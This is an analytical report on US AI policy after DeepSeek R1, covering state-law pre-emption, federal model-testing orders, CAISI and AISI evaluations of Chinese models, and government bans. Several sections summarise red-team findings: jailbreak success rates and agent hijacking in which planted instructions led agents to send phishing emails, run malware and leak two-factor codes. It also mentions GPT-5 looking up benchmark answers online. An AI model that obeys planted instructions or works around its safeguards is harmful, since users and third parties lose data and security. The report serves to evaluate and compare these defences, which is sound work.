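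These requests served OpenAI's interests, and it would have wanted them without DeepSeek. But its proposal went beyond deregulation by treating federal testing as compatible with speed. Companies would accept a single set of federal tests in exchange for relief from state laws. Anthropic also responded to the White House that month, but asked for tighter chip controls and a stronger federal capacity to test models for security risks.

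Congress first tried to pre-empt state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not compete with China while following different rules in each state. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general objected, as did senators who wanted to protect children and musicians. Negotiators tried shortening the ban and tying it to federal broadband money, but their last compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

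The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even the ban's main Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once the deal had fallen through. The vote is still a useful test of whether R1 led to lighter rules. Competition with China was among the main arguments for the ban, but five months after the market fell, that argument did not persuade enough Republicans to pass it. States continued to legislate, and that September Newsom signed a narrower California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

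### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, almost exactly at the 180-day deadline Trump had set in January. The plan contained more than 90 proposals under three headings: faster innovation, more data centres and power, and international diplomacy and security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a later fact sheet, describes it mainly as a call to remove "onerous regulations". This is incomplete, because the plan drew on all three readings of R1.

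| Reading | What the plan proposed |
|---|---|
| Deregulation | Find and remove federal rules that hinder AI; steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules |
| Export control | Explore ways to verify the location of advanced chips; close gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment; press allies to adopt similar controls |
| Security | Have CAISI test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions; look for security flaws in adversaries' AI systems |

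The proposals were compatible because they put burdens on different groups. American developers would face fewer rules, chip exporters would face stricter ones, and government testers would examine Chinese models. An official could support all three without deciding why DeepSeek had succeeded.

The plan still contained tensions. Nvidia is also an American company, and earlier that month the administration had told it that it could resume H20 sales to China. The plan also encouraged American developers to publish open-weight models, on the grounds that these had strategic value because they could become global standards. Third Way had made this argument soon after R1. But if a Chinese developer can download an American model and train it further, publishing weights shares some of the lead that chip controls are supposed to protect.

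The plan still included work on safety. It asked CAISI to work with American developers on testing their strongest models for national security risks, and it proposed research into how models work and how to control them. The stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and in other settings where lives are at stake. The Commerce Department had given a similar reason in its proposed rule ten months earlier. The argument that safety builds trust in AI products had survived a change of president in a narrower form, with the government itself as the customer that needed to trust the product.

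Trump ordered the plan before the market reacted to R1, and officials would have filled it with deregulation without R1. The plan did not name DeepSeek. R1 better explains the plan's interest in open weights and in testing Chinese models, since few people in Washington had thought of Chinese models as serious rivals before January 2025. Even that interest may not have come from R1 alone, because other Chinese companies had released good open-weight models by July, though DeepSeek was the best known.

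### The December order on state laws

Supporters of pre-emption tried again in late 2025 to pass it, this time as part of the annual defence bill. They failed, and on 11 December Trump signed an order of his own, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order opens by presenting American leadership in AI as a source of national and economic security and dominance, and it refers to a race with adversaries.

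Because an executive order cannot cancel a state law, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would set a single national standard but leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety. The administration released its legislative framework in March 2026.

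By then DeepSeek had become one part of a general argument about China. The people who wrote the order had a simpler reason for it. American companies disliked complying with different laws in different states, and had been asking for pre-emption long before R1. R1 gave them a new example that was unusually persuasive for a few months, but Congress twice declined to act on it.

### Why federal testing came back

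In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws. OpenAI then announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had similar abilities. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), these two models effectively reshaped the administration's approach to AI. Banks and government agencies worried that criminals or hostile states would soon have such tools.

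Officials drafted an order for the government to examine the strongest models before release. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* reports that an early version would have required companies to take part, and that officials later made participation voluntary. Companies would have offered access to their models up to 90 days before release. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May.

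Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left the White House by then, had reportedly pressed him to stop (Reuters, *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China*, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). According to Engadget, officials were surprised because Sacks had earlier told them he could live with it.

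Twelve days later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was nearly the same but cut the period for government access from 90 days to 30. Mondaq describes this as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

The new order and Biden's were both meant to show the government what the strongest models could do, but they went about it differently.

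| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability |
| What companies do | Must report plans, security measures and test results | May give the government access up to 30 days before trusted partners get it |
| Who tests | Mainly the company | The government |
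| Main risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations, self-copying | Cyberattacks |
| Power to block a release | None in the reporting rules | None; the order rules out compulsory licensing |

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, the final decision on which models count. Choosing models by what they can do avoids the flaw that R1 exposed in Biden's threshold, since a small but capable model would still qualify. There is no sign that officials had DeepSeek in mind when they chose this method. They were worried about hacking, so it made sense to measure models' hacking ability directly.

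Trump's order is weaker than Biden's because companies can refuse to take part, but it goes further by having the government examine the model itself instead of reading the company's test results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order Trump had revoked, and that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Companies have good reason to volunteer if they know the government may do this.

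Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it would give officials more ways to control AI. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that because the threshold is classified, the public cannot judge whether the NSA applies it consistently. The secrecy is also a problem for the argument that safety earns foreign customers' trust, since test results cannot reassure customers who never see them.

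### China's part in the decision

China was a minor reason for the new testing but the main public reason for delaying it. The order refers to theft by "adversaries" without naming any country, and the models that prompted it were American. Supporters argued that hostile states might misuse such tools, and the concern about theft may include distillation, which American companies had complained of since R1. Chinese progress also gave officials a reason to hurry. If Chinese developers are about six months behind, one of them could have a model like Mythos by the autumn and might publish its weights. The order's programme for finding and fixing software flaws makes sense as preparation for that, though the order does not give this reason.

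Trump's worry about the lead was real but easy to exaggerate. A review mostly delays sales, because a company can keep training its next model while officials examine the current one. If American models are six months ahead, a 90-day delay would erase half of that lead, and a 30-day delay a sixth, only if the review stopped all progress. Chinese developers would also have to wait longer for a new American model to learn from. The cost to the companies would still be considerable, especially if a domestic rival chose not to take part, but the sales they lost to that rival would stay with an American company.

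Domestic politics may matter more from now on. Engadget suggested that Trump was responding partly to voters angry about job losses and electricity bills. Officials later circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for companies that build the strongest models, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had made little progress. In early November 2026, after sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections, the White House cancelled a panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) linked the cancellation to voters turning against AI in the election.

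## What did safety and security tests find in DeepSeek's models?

The U.S. government began testing Chinese models in 2025, before Trump's June 2026 order on testing American ones. Private researchers started within weeks of R1's release, and almost all of them found DeepSeek's safeguards easy to defeat. Their estimates of how easy vary widely, and a model that is easy to attack isn't necessarily a danger to the United States.

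### The first tests of R1

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In early 2025, researchers at the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to jailbreak R1 and five American models: GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to SecurityWeek, they ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. R1 was the only model that the program jailbroke on all 50 prompts.

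Fifty prompts are enough to support a result this lopsided, because a model that resisted 6% of such attacks would fail all 50 only about one time in twenty. R1's true failure rate against that program was therefore probably above 94%. Its rank as the only model at 100% is less informative, since it shows only that each of the others blocked at least one prompt.

Amodei said DeepSeek did worse than almost any other model on Anthropic's test, which covered only hard-to-find information about biological weapons. That is a better measure of danger than HarmBench, because a jailbroken model gives a criminal little help if it only repeats what a search engine would show. But Amodei didn't say how many questions Anthropic asked, what the scores were or which DeepSeek model it tested, so outsiders can't check the result.

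*DeepSeek-R1* describes the company's own jailbreak tests, which randomly combined 2,232 jailbreak instructions with questions from its safety tests. With filtering systems included, the overall refusal rate was 79.8% for R1 and 87.3% for o1. DeepSeek conceded that open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks without such filtering.

The results for R1 and its May 2025 update cover a wide range:

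| Testers | Model | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania | R1 | Automatic program on 50 prompts | Complied with 100% |
| DeepSeek | R1, with filtering | 2,232 instructions combined with safety questions | Refused 79.8% |
| FlagEval | R1-0528 | 96 prompts adapted from known tactics | Complied with 39.6% |
| CAISI | R1-0528 | A common technique on overtly malicious requests | Complied with 94% |

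FlagEval and CAISI tested the same model and reported failure rates of 39.6% and 94%. They used different attacks, requests and graders, and any of these could account for much of the gap. The subject of the request also matters a good deal. In tests without a jailbreak, the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that R1-0528 answered 15 of 20 requests about cybercrime and none of 20 about harassment. No single figure is DeepSeek's failure rate, and models can be compared reliably only if they faced the same attack in the same test.

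### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, after the AI Action Plan had asked for tests of Chinese models. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), it was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with the leading American models published by a government agency. CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

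NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement by CAISI's parent body, reported that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. V3.1 was the best DeepSeek model. CAISI listed eight of the performance scores again that December, when it published its test of another Chinese model (the figures are percentages of tasks solved):

| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 |
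|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Hacking | Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| General knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| Knowledge in several languages | MMMLU | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| School competition mathematics | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
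| School competition mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

NIST's headline claim was that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than V3.1 in software engineering and hacking. Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the software tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a relative gap of 22% but an absolute gap of 12 percentage points. On the two hacking tests, the best American model solved more than 80% more tasks than V3.1, so the gap there was much larger than the headline figure.

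In the evaluation, "the best U.S. model" usually meant GPT-5. DeepSeek's V3.1 beat Opus 4 on the science test and both mathematics tests, and came within a point or so of GPT-5 and Opus 4 on general knowledge. The evaluation shows that OpenAI's strongest model was well ahead of DeepSeek's, particularly at hacking, but not that American models as a group were.

The gpt-oss results give the least support to Commerce Secretary Lutnick's claim that the report showed "American AI dominates". gpt-oss was the only American open-weight model in CAISI's evaluation, which made it the closest counterpart to V3.1. It beat V3.1 on both hacking tests but lost on the other six. When OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had placed the larger version behind R1-0528 but noted that the OpenAI model was much smaller than DeepSeek's (quoted in Willison, 2025).

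A small part of GPT-5's lead at hacking comes from looking up answers online. CAISI examined transcripts of its Cybench runs and found three cases in which GPT-5 had done this, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so even if GPT-5 could not otherwise have solved three of them, the lookups explain at most 7.5 points of its 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

### Why the cheap model cost more

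CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to perform at a similar level across 13 benchmarks. Axios identified the model as GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. The finding got a lot of attention because DeepSeek had become famous for being cheap.

The figure is the cost of finishing a task. Developers charge for each token, so a model with a low price per token can still cost more if it needs more tokens or more attempts. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that GPT-5-mini matched or beat V3.1 at lower cost once CAISI counted retries and calls to outside tools. A job that cost $1.00 with V3.1 would cost about $0.65 with GPT-5-mini.

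The result depends on which models CAISI paired. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI chose GPT-5-mini because its performance was close to V3.1's, and acknowledged that such comparisons have limits. The choice is reasonable, since a buyer who wants that level of performance should look for the cheapest model that provides it. But the figure doesn't apply to someone who runs V3.1 on their own machines and pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens.

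### Hijacking and jailbreaks

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as an email account or a web browser, to do a job for its user. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The user may have done nothing wrong and may never notice.

CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment where it had planted malicious instructions. It reported that R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, was on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. Ticong reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. For phishing emails, Daily Security Review reported a rate of 48% for V3.1 and 0% for the leading American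 model.

A ratio of 12 gives little information about the absolute risk. If an American agent leaks a login code in 4% of attacks, a company whose agents face hundreds of such attacks will still lose codes. CAISI has also shown that a good score can be misleading. An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when CAISI wrote new attacks for that model. An attacker with time to study an American model would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest.

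CAISI reported that, with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. That gap is too large to be plausibly explained by disagreements over grading. The figures are also consistent with Cisco's earlier result for R1.

NIST's announcement compares DeepSeek's models with American "frontier" models in the hijacking test and American "reference" models in the jailbreak test, but it doesn't list the models in either group. Readers therefore can't tell from it how gpt-oss, the American model that most resembles DeepSeek's, did on its own.

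CAISI also ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as services, whose owners can add filters outside the model. In a 2026 assessment of another Chinese model, CAISI said its security tests left those filters on because the public gets the models with them on. This is the right comparison for a company choosing between using OpenAI's service and running DeepSeek's weights itself, but it's a poor measure of how well each developer trained its model to refuse, since some of the American advantage may come from the filters. CAISI did not test the filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service.

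### The censorship test

According to Daily Security Review, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. CAISI's graders looked for inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. In CAISI's scoring, a model's score is the average share of the Party's claims on each question that its answer agrees with. Ticong reported these scores:

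| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| V3.1 | 5% | 12% |
| American reference models | 2 to 3% | 2 to 3% |

NIST described this as "four times as many" false narratives as the American models, which is accurate but sounds worse than 5% or 12%. With 190 questions, the particular choice of questions could shift a score of 5% by up to about three points either way, so the difference in English could be due to chance. The difference in Chinese is much clearer.

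CAISI found a large gap between the languages, but *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and got nearly the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. DeepSeek refused most often. The results probably differ partly because chatbots such as DeepSeek's block topics with separate filters, while CAISI tested only the model weights. People who use DeepSeek's app probably get more censorship than people who run the model themselves.

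Still, some of the censorship is in the weights. In *R1dacted* (2025), researchers collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and gave them to V3, which censored about 13%. Choosing prompts that R1 censors exaggerates the contrast. But the two models share a base, so a difference this large suggests that much of R1's censorship came from later training and not from the base model's training data.

CAISI's score counts false claims, so it also misses propaganda that contains none. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, points out that the Party aims to guide opinion as well as to suppress facts, for example by stressing some facts and drowning out others. The 12% may therefore understate the Party's influence on V3.1's answers in Chinese.

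### Was the evaluation a "political hit piece"?

Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called NIST's evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes versions of open models with the refusals removed, so he has a stake in the argument. He complained that NIST offered no evidence of back doors or spying, confused the risks of DeepSeek's app with those of its weights, and left out other open models.

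He was right about back doors, but NIST didn't claim in its announcement to have found any. It said the models' security flaws and censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. According to MeriTalk, CAISI also warned that its results were preliminary and that including a model in the report was not an endorsement.

Lutnick's claims went much further. He described the evaluation as "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI had tested three models from one company in one country, which can't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributes the phrase "adversary AI" to the report as well. The phrase came from the AI Action Plan, which had told CAISI to assess "adversary AI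 systems" before the testing began. Hartford's charge applies more to Lutnick's statement than to CAISI's measurements.

Hartford was wrong that NIST had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since gpt-oss was among the seven models it tested. But he was right that Llama and Mistral were absent. Without them, the evaluation can't show whether a weakness is specific to DeepSeek's models or common to open models. He also objected to CAISI's private benchmarks, which nobody else can reproduce. If CAISI published them, though, developers could train on the questions.

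His objection that NIST tested for Chinese bias and ignored American bias is fair too. CAISI measured agreement with one government's claims, so its results show that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese propaganda more than American models do, but not which models are more biased overall. His explanation, that a model trained on Chinese data naturally reflects Chinese views, is harder to reconcile with the difference between R1 and V3.

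Hartford invited readers to run DeepSeek's weights on their own machine and watch the network for data leaving. With a chatbot they would see none, which answers the worry that the weights send data to Beijing. But an agent running on the same machine can still be hijacked. If it can send email and it obeys a stranger's message asking for the user's login codes, it will send them out. CAISI tested the weights on its own servers, the arrangement Hartford considered safe.

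### When a weakness is a threat

DeepSeek's different weaknesses put different people at risk. Hijacking mostly endangers whoever deploys the agent, and the attacker can be any criminal, with or without a link to China. The finding gives a bank good reason not to let a DeepSeek agent manage its email, or to add strong checks if it does. The bank would have equally good reason to avoid an American model with the same flaw. Hijacking becomes a national security problem when government offices or power companies use such agents.

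Jailbreaks endanger third parties because a criminal could use the model's help against them. But the gap between 94% and 8% matters less than it seems for open-weight models, because a criminal who downloads one can train away its refusals. Mowshowitz had argued this about R1, and CAISI accepted the point in 2026. Even if R1-0528 had refused every request in the test, a determined criminal would have been only slightly worse off.

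For misuse, a model's ability matters more than whether it refuses harmful requests. In September 2025 V3.1 solved 40% of Cybench's problems, against 74% for GPT-5, so an attacker had more to gain from a jailbroken GPT-5 than from a V3.1 that complied with every request. CAISI's performance findings therefore made its jailbreak findings less alarming, although Lutnick presented both as reasons to worry about DeepSeek. The jailbreak findings will matter more once Chinese open-weight models become good at hacking.

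People outside DeepSeek can also fix some of these flaws. Ticong reported that Huawei and Zhejiang University had made a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Huawei says it blocks nearly all common threats, though the company has an interest in saying so. Customers of closed models, by contrast, have to wait for the developer to act.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4

In November 2025, CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, though Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, higher than GPT-5. On an expanded version of the censorship test, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's claims in Chinese, much like R1-0528's, but with only 7% in English.

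The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro had a more ambitious aim. CAISI (2026) wanted to measure how far behind the model was in months. It used item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, nine of which V4 Pro took. It reported them on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro got 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI found that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, an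 American model that OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

Most of the gap comes from a few benchmarks:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Share of the weight among the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking contest problems (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% | 20% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% | 20% |
| Moving software between programming languages (PortBench) | 44% | 78% | 10% |
| Six others in software, science and mathematics | 74 to 97% | 79 to 100% | 50% |

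CAISI weighted five subjects equally, so hacking and abstract reasoning together carried 40% of the weight, though each had only one of V4 Pro's nine benchmarks. On six others, V4 Pro was never more than seven points behind GPT-5.5. Giving more weight to mathematics would have shortened the measured lag. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the tasks.

But there are good reasons to trust the three benchmarks with the large gaps. High scores on easier tests leave little room for a better model to pull ahead. Two of the three are also not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train on them, and CAISI committed to the whole set before it saw any results. CAISI noted that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models only two months old, though DeepSeek's own paper put it three to six months behind.

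The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's chart as showing a growing American lead. It contrasted the chart with Artificial Analysis's index, which showed a fairly steady gap, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. In its text, CAISI claims only that the American frontier tends to be about eight months ahead, which is consistent with a steady gap.

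The cost finding is evidence against a simple political bias, because this time the Chinese model was cheaper on most benchmarks. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The range is wide because the two companies' prices differ by type of token. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75, but only $0.0145 for input the model had already processed, about a fifth of OpenAI's price. Its output was also cheaper, at $3.48 against $4.50. V4 Pro therefore costs less for an agent that rereads a long file at every step, but can cost more for a short question.

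### Safeguards and hacking ability in 2026

The next Chinese model CAISI examined undermined the idea that Chinese or open-weight models are inherently insecure. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test in which agents worked with simulated email, calendars and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used the most effective one for each model and situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to create new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones.

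GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. Its safeguards were much weaker when the purpose was less obvious. It didn't refuse any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

If a Chinese company could publish weights that resisted known hijacking attacks, DeepSeek's poor results in 2025 probably reflected how little effort it had put into security. This weakens the trust version of the safety argument, in which American companies win customers because their models are more secure. That advantage has to last, and it shrank within nine months of CAISI's first evaluation.

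Hacking ability was growing at the same time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A week after the release, the British government's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint test. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers reported two main results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
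|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine: tasks on which the model took full control | 0 | 20 on average |
| Attacking a simulated company network in 32 steps: average step reached | 17 | 28.5 |

The testers estimated that the network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had finished it in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is too few to give a reliable rate, but it shows that the model can do it. Only four models, all closed, had done it before. The simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so the result applies to small and badly protected companies. To measure the American models' full capabilities, the testers had also switched off the companies' outer filters, which are on in the public versions.

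Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. DeepSeek's models in 2025 also had weak safeguards, but they were not very capable, which limited the harm. Kimi K3 was considerably more capable, and once Moonshot publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them. The joint test supports the claim that Chinese open-weight models are a security problem more strongly than the DeepSeek evaluation did. However, an American open-weight model with the same abilities would carry the same risk.

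### Measuring the gap

By late 2026 there were many estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro and GPT-5 | About 8 |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 |
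| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the British figure and adds that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the estimates by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

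CAISI's two estimates seem to show China gaining two months between April and June, but some of that gain may come from the lack of an abstract reasoning test in CAISI's results for GLM-5.2. Abstract reasoning was one of the subjects in which V4 Pro had trailed most.

Estimates in percentages vary even more. In *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily put it at 3% in October. Weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 28%. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index, adding tests on which Chinese models did worse. Percentage gaps depend so much on the choice of tests that figures from different indexes can't show a trend.

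The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the date of the test. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, just after its release. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released stronger models. CAISI usually tests a Chinese model within weeks of its release, when the gap is smallest.

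## Did R1 lead to limits on Chinese models?

The US Navy issued the first American ban on DeepSeek on 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release and before private researchers had published their safety tests. It told service members not to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity", citing security and ethical concerns about their origin and use. Other agencies and several state governors imposed restrictions within three weeks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), a review by lawyers who advise government contractors.

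| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they barred |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January | US Navy | Any use, for work or privately |
| 28 January | The Pentagon's network agency | Access from Pentagon networks |
| About 30 January | House of Representatives | Use on House phones, computers and tablets |
| 31 January | NASA | Use with agency data, devices or networks |
| 31 January | Texas | Chinese AI apps on state devices |
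| February | South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries | Access from government computers |
| 10 February | New York | The app on state devices and networks |
| 11 February | Virginia | The app on state devices and networks, including use by contractors |
| March | US Commerce Department | Use by its staff |

R1 caused these bans. They followed its release, nearly all of them named DeepSeek, and nobody could have planned them earlier because few officials had heard of the company. Officials could act so quickly partly because they already had a precedent in the federal rules against telecommunications equipment from Huawei.

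The bans kept government employees from typing sensitive information into a service with servers in China. They had little to do with the flaws that Cisco and CAISI later measured, and they did not affect private companies that ran R1's weights on their own machines.

### The bills in Congress

On 7 February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Gottheimer called the company "a five-alarm national security fire". A Senate bill would have given the White House budget office 60 days to write rules for removing the app from executive agencies. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the Senate bill applied to applications and services from DeepSeek's owner, High-Flyer, so an American company's product built on R1's weights would probably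 not have been covered.

Other members used DeepSeek to promote older ideas. On the same day as Gottheimer and LaHood, Representative Mark Green introduced a bill to control transfers of American technology to China. He had introduced a bill with identical text in 2023, but now presented it as a response to DeepSeek. In January, Senator Hawley had proposed a much broader separation of the two countries' AI industries, which could have made it illegal to use DeepSeek's models in the United States.

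In December 2025 Congress restricted DeepSeek only on the intelligence agencies' systems, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. It did not pass a government-wide ban. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wanted to ban AI models from all "foreign adversary" countries on federal systems, but his No Adversarial AI Act had not passed as of October 2026.

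### The House committee's four charges

The House Select Committee on China (2025), chaired by Moolenaar, published the most influential case against DeepSeek on 16 April 2025. Its report called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security" and made four charges against it, some better supported than others.

The charge about data was the easiest to support. The committee found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government had designated as a Chinese military company. Chinese law gives the state wide access to companies' systems, so it could probably obtain the data. The committee's finding does not show that the state had done so. Even the Department of Homeland Security, when it acted against DeepSeek in 2026, wrote only that using the app "may result in the transfer of sensitive data".

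The committee's second charge was that DeepSeek covertly changed its answers to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. Later tests confirmed that R1 censors many subjects, though CAISI found only small differences from American models in English. The committee also reported that social media accounts linked to China promoted R1 at its release, which suggests Beijing was interested in the model but isn't evidence of how it works.

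The third charge was that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to copy American models. OpenAI had made the same allegation in January, and American agencies later published stronger claims.

Finally, the committee charged that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips "currently restricted" from export to China. That phrase covered the H20, which Washington had restricted only a week earlier. Of the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate, only the H100s had been banned all along.

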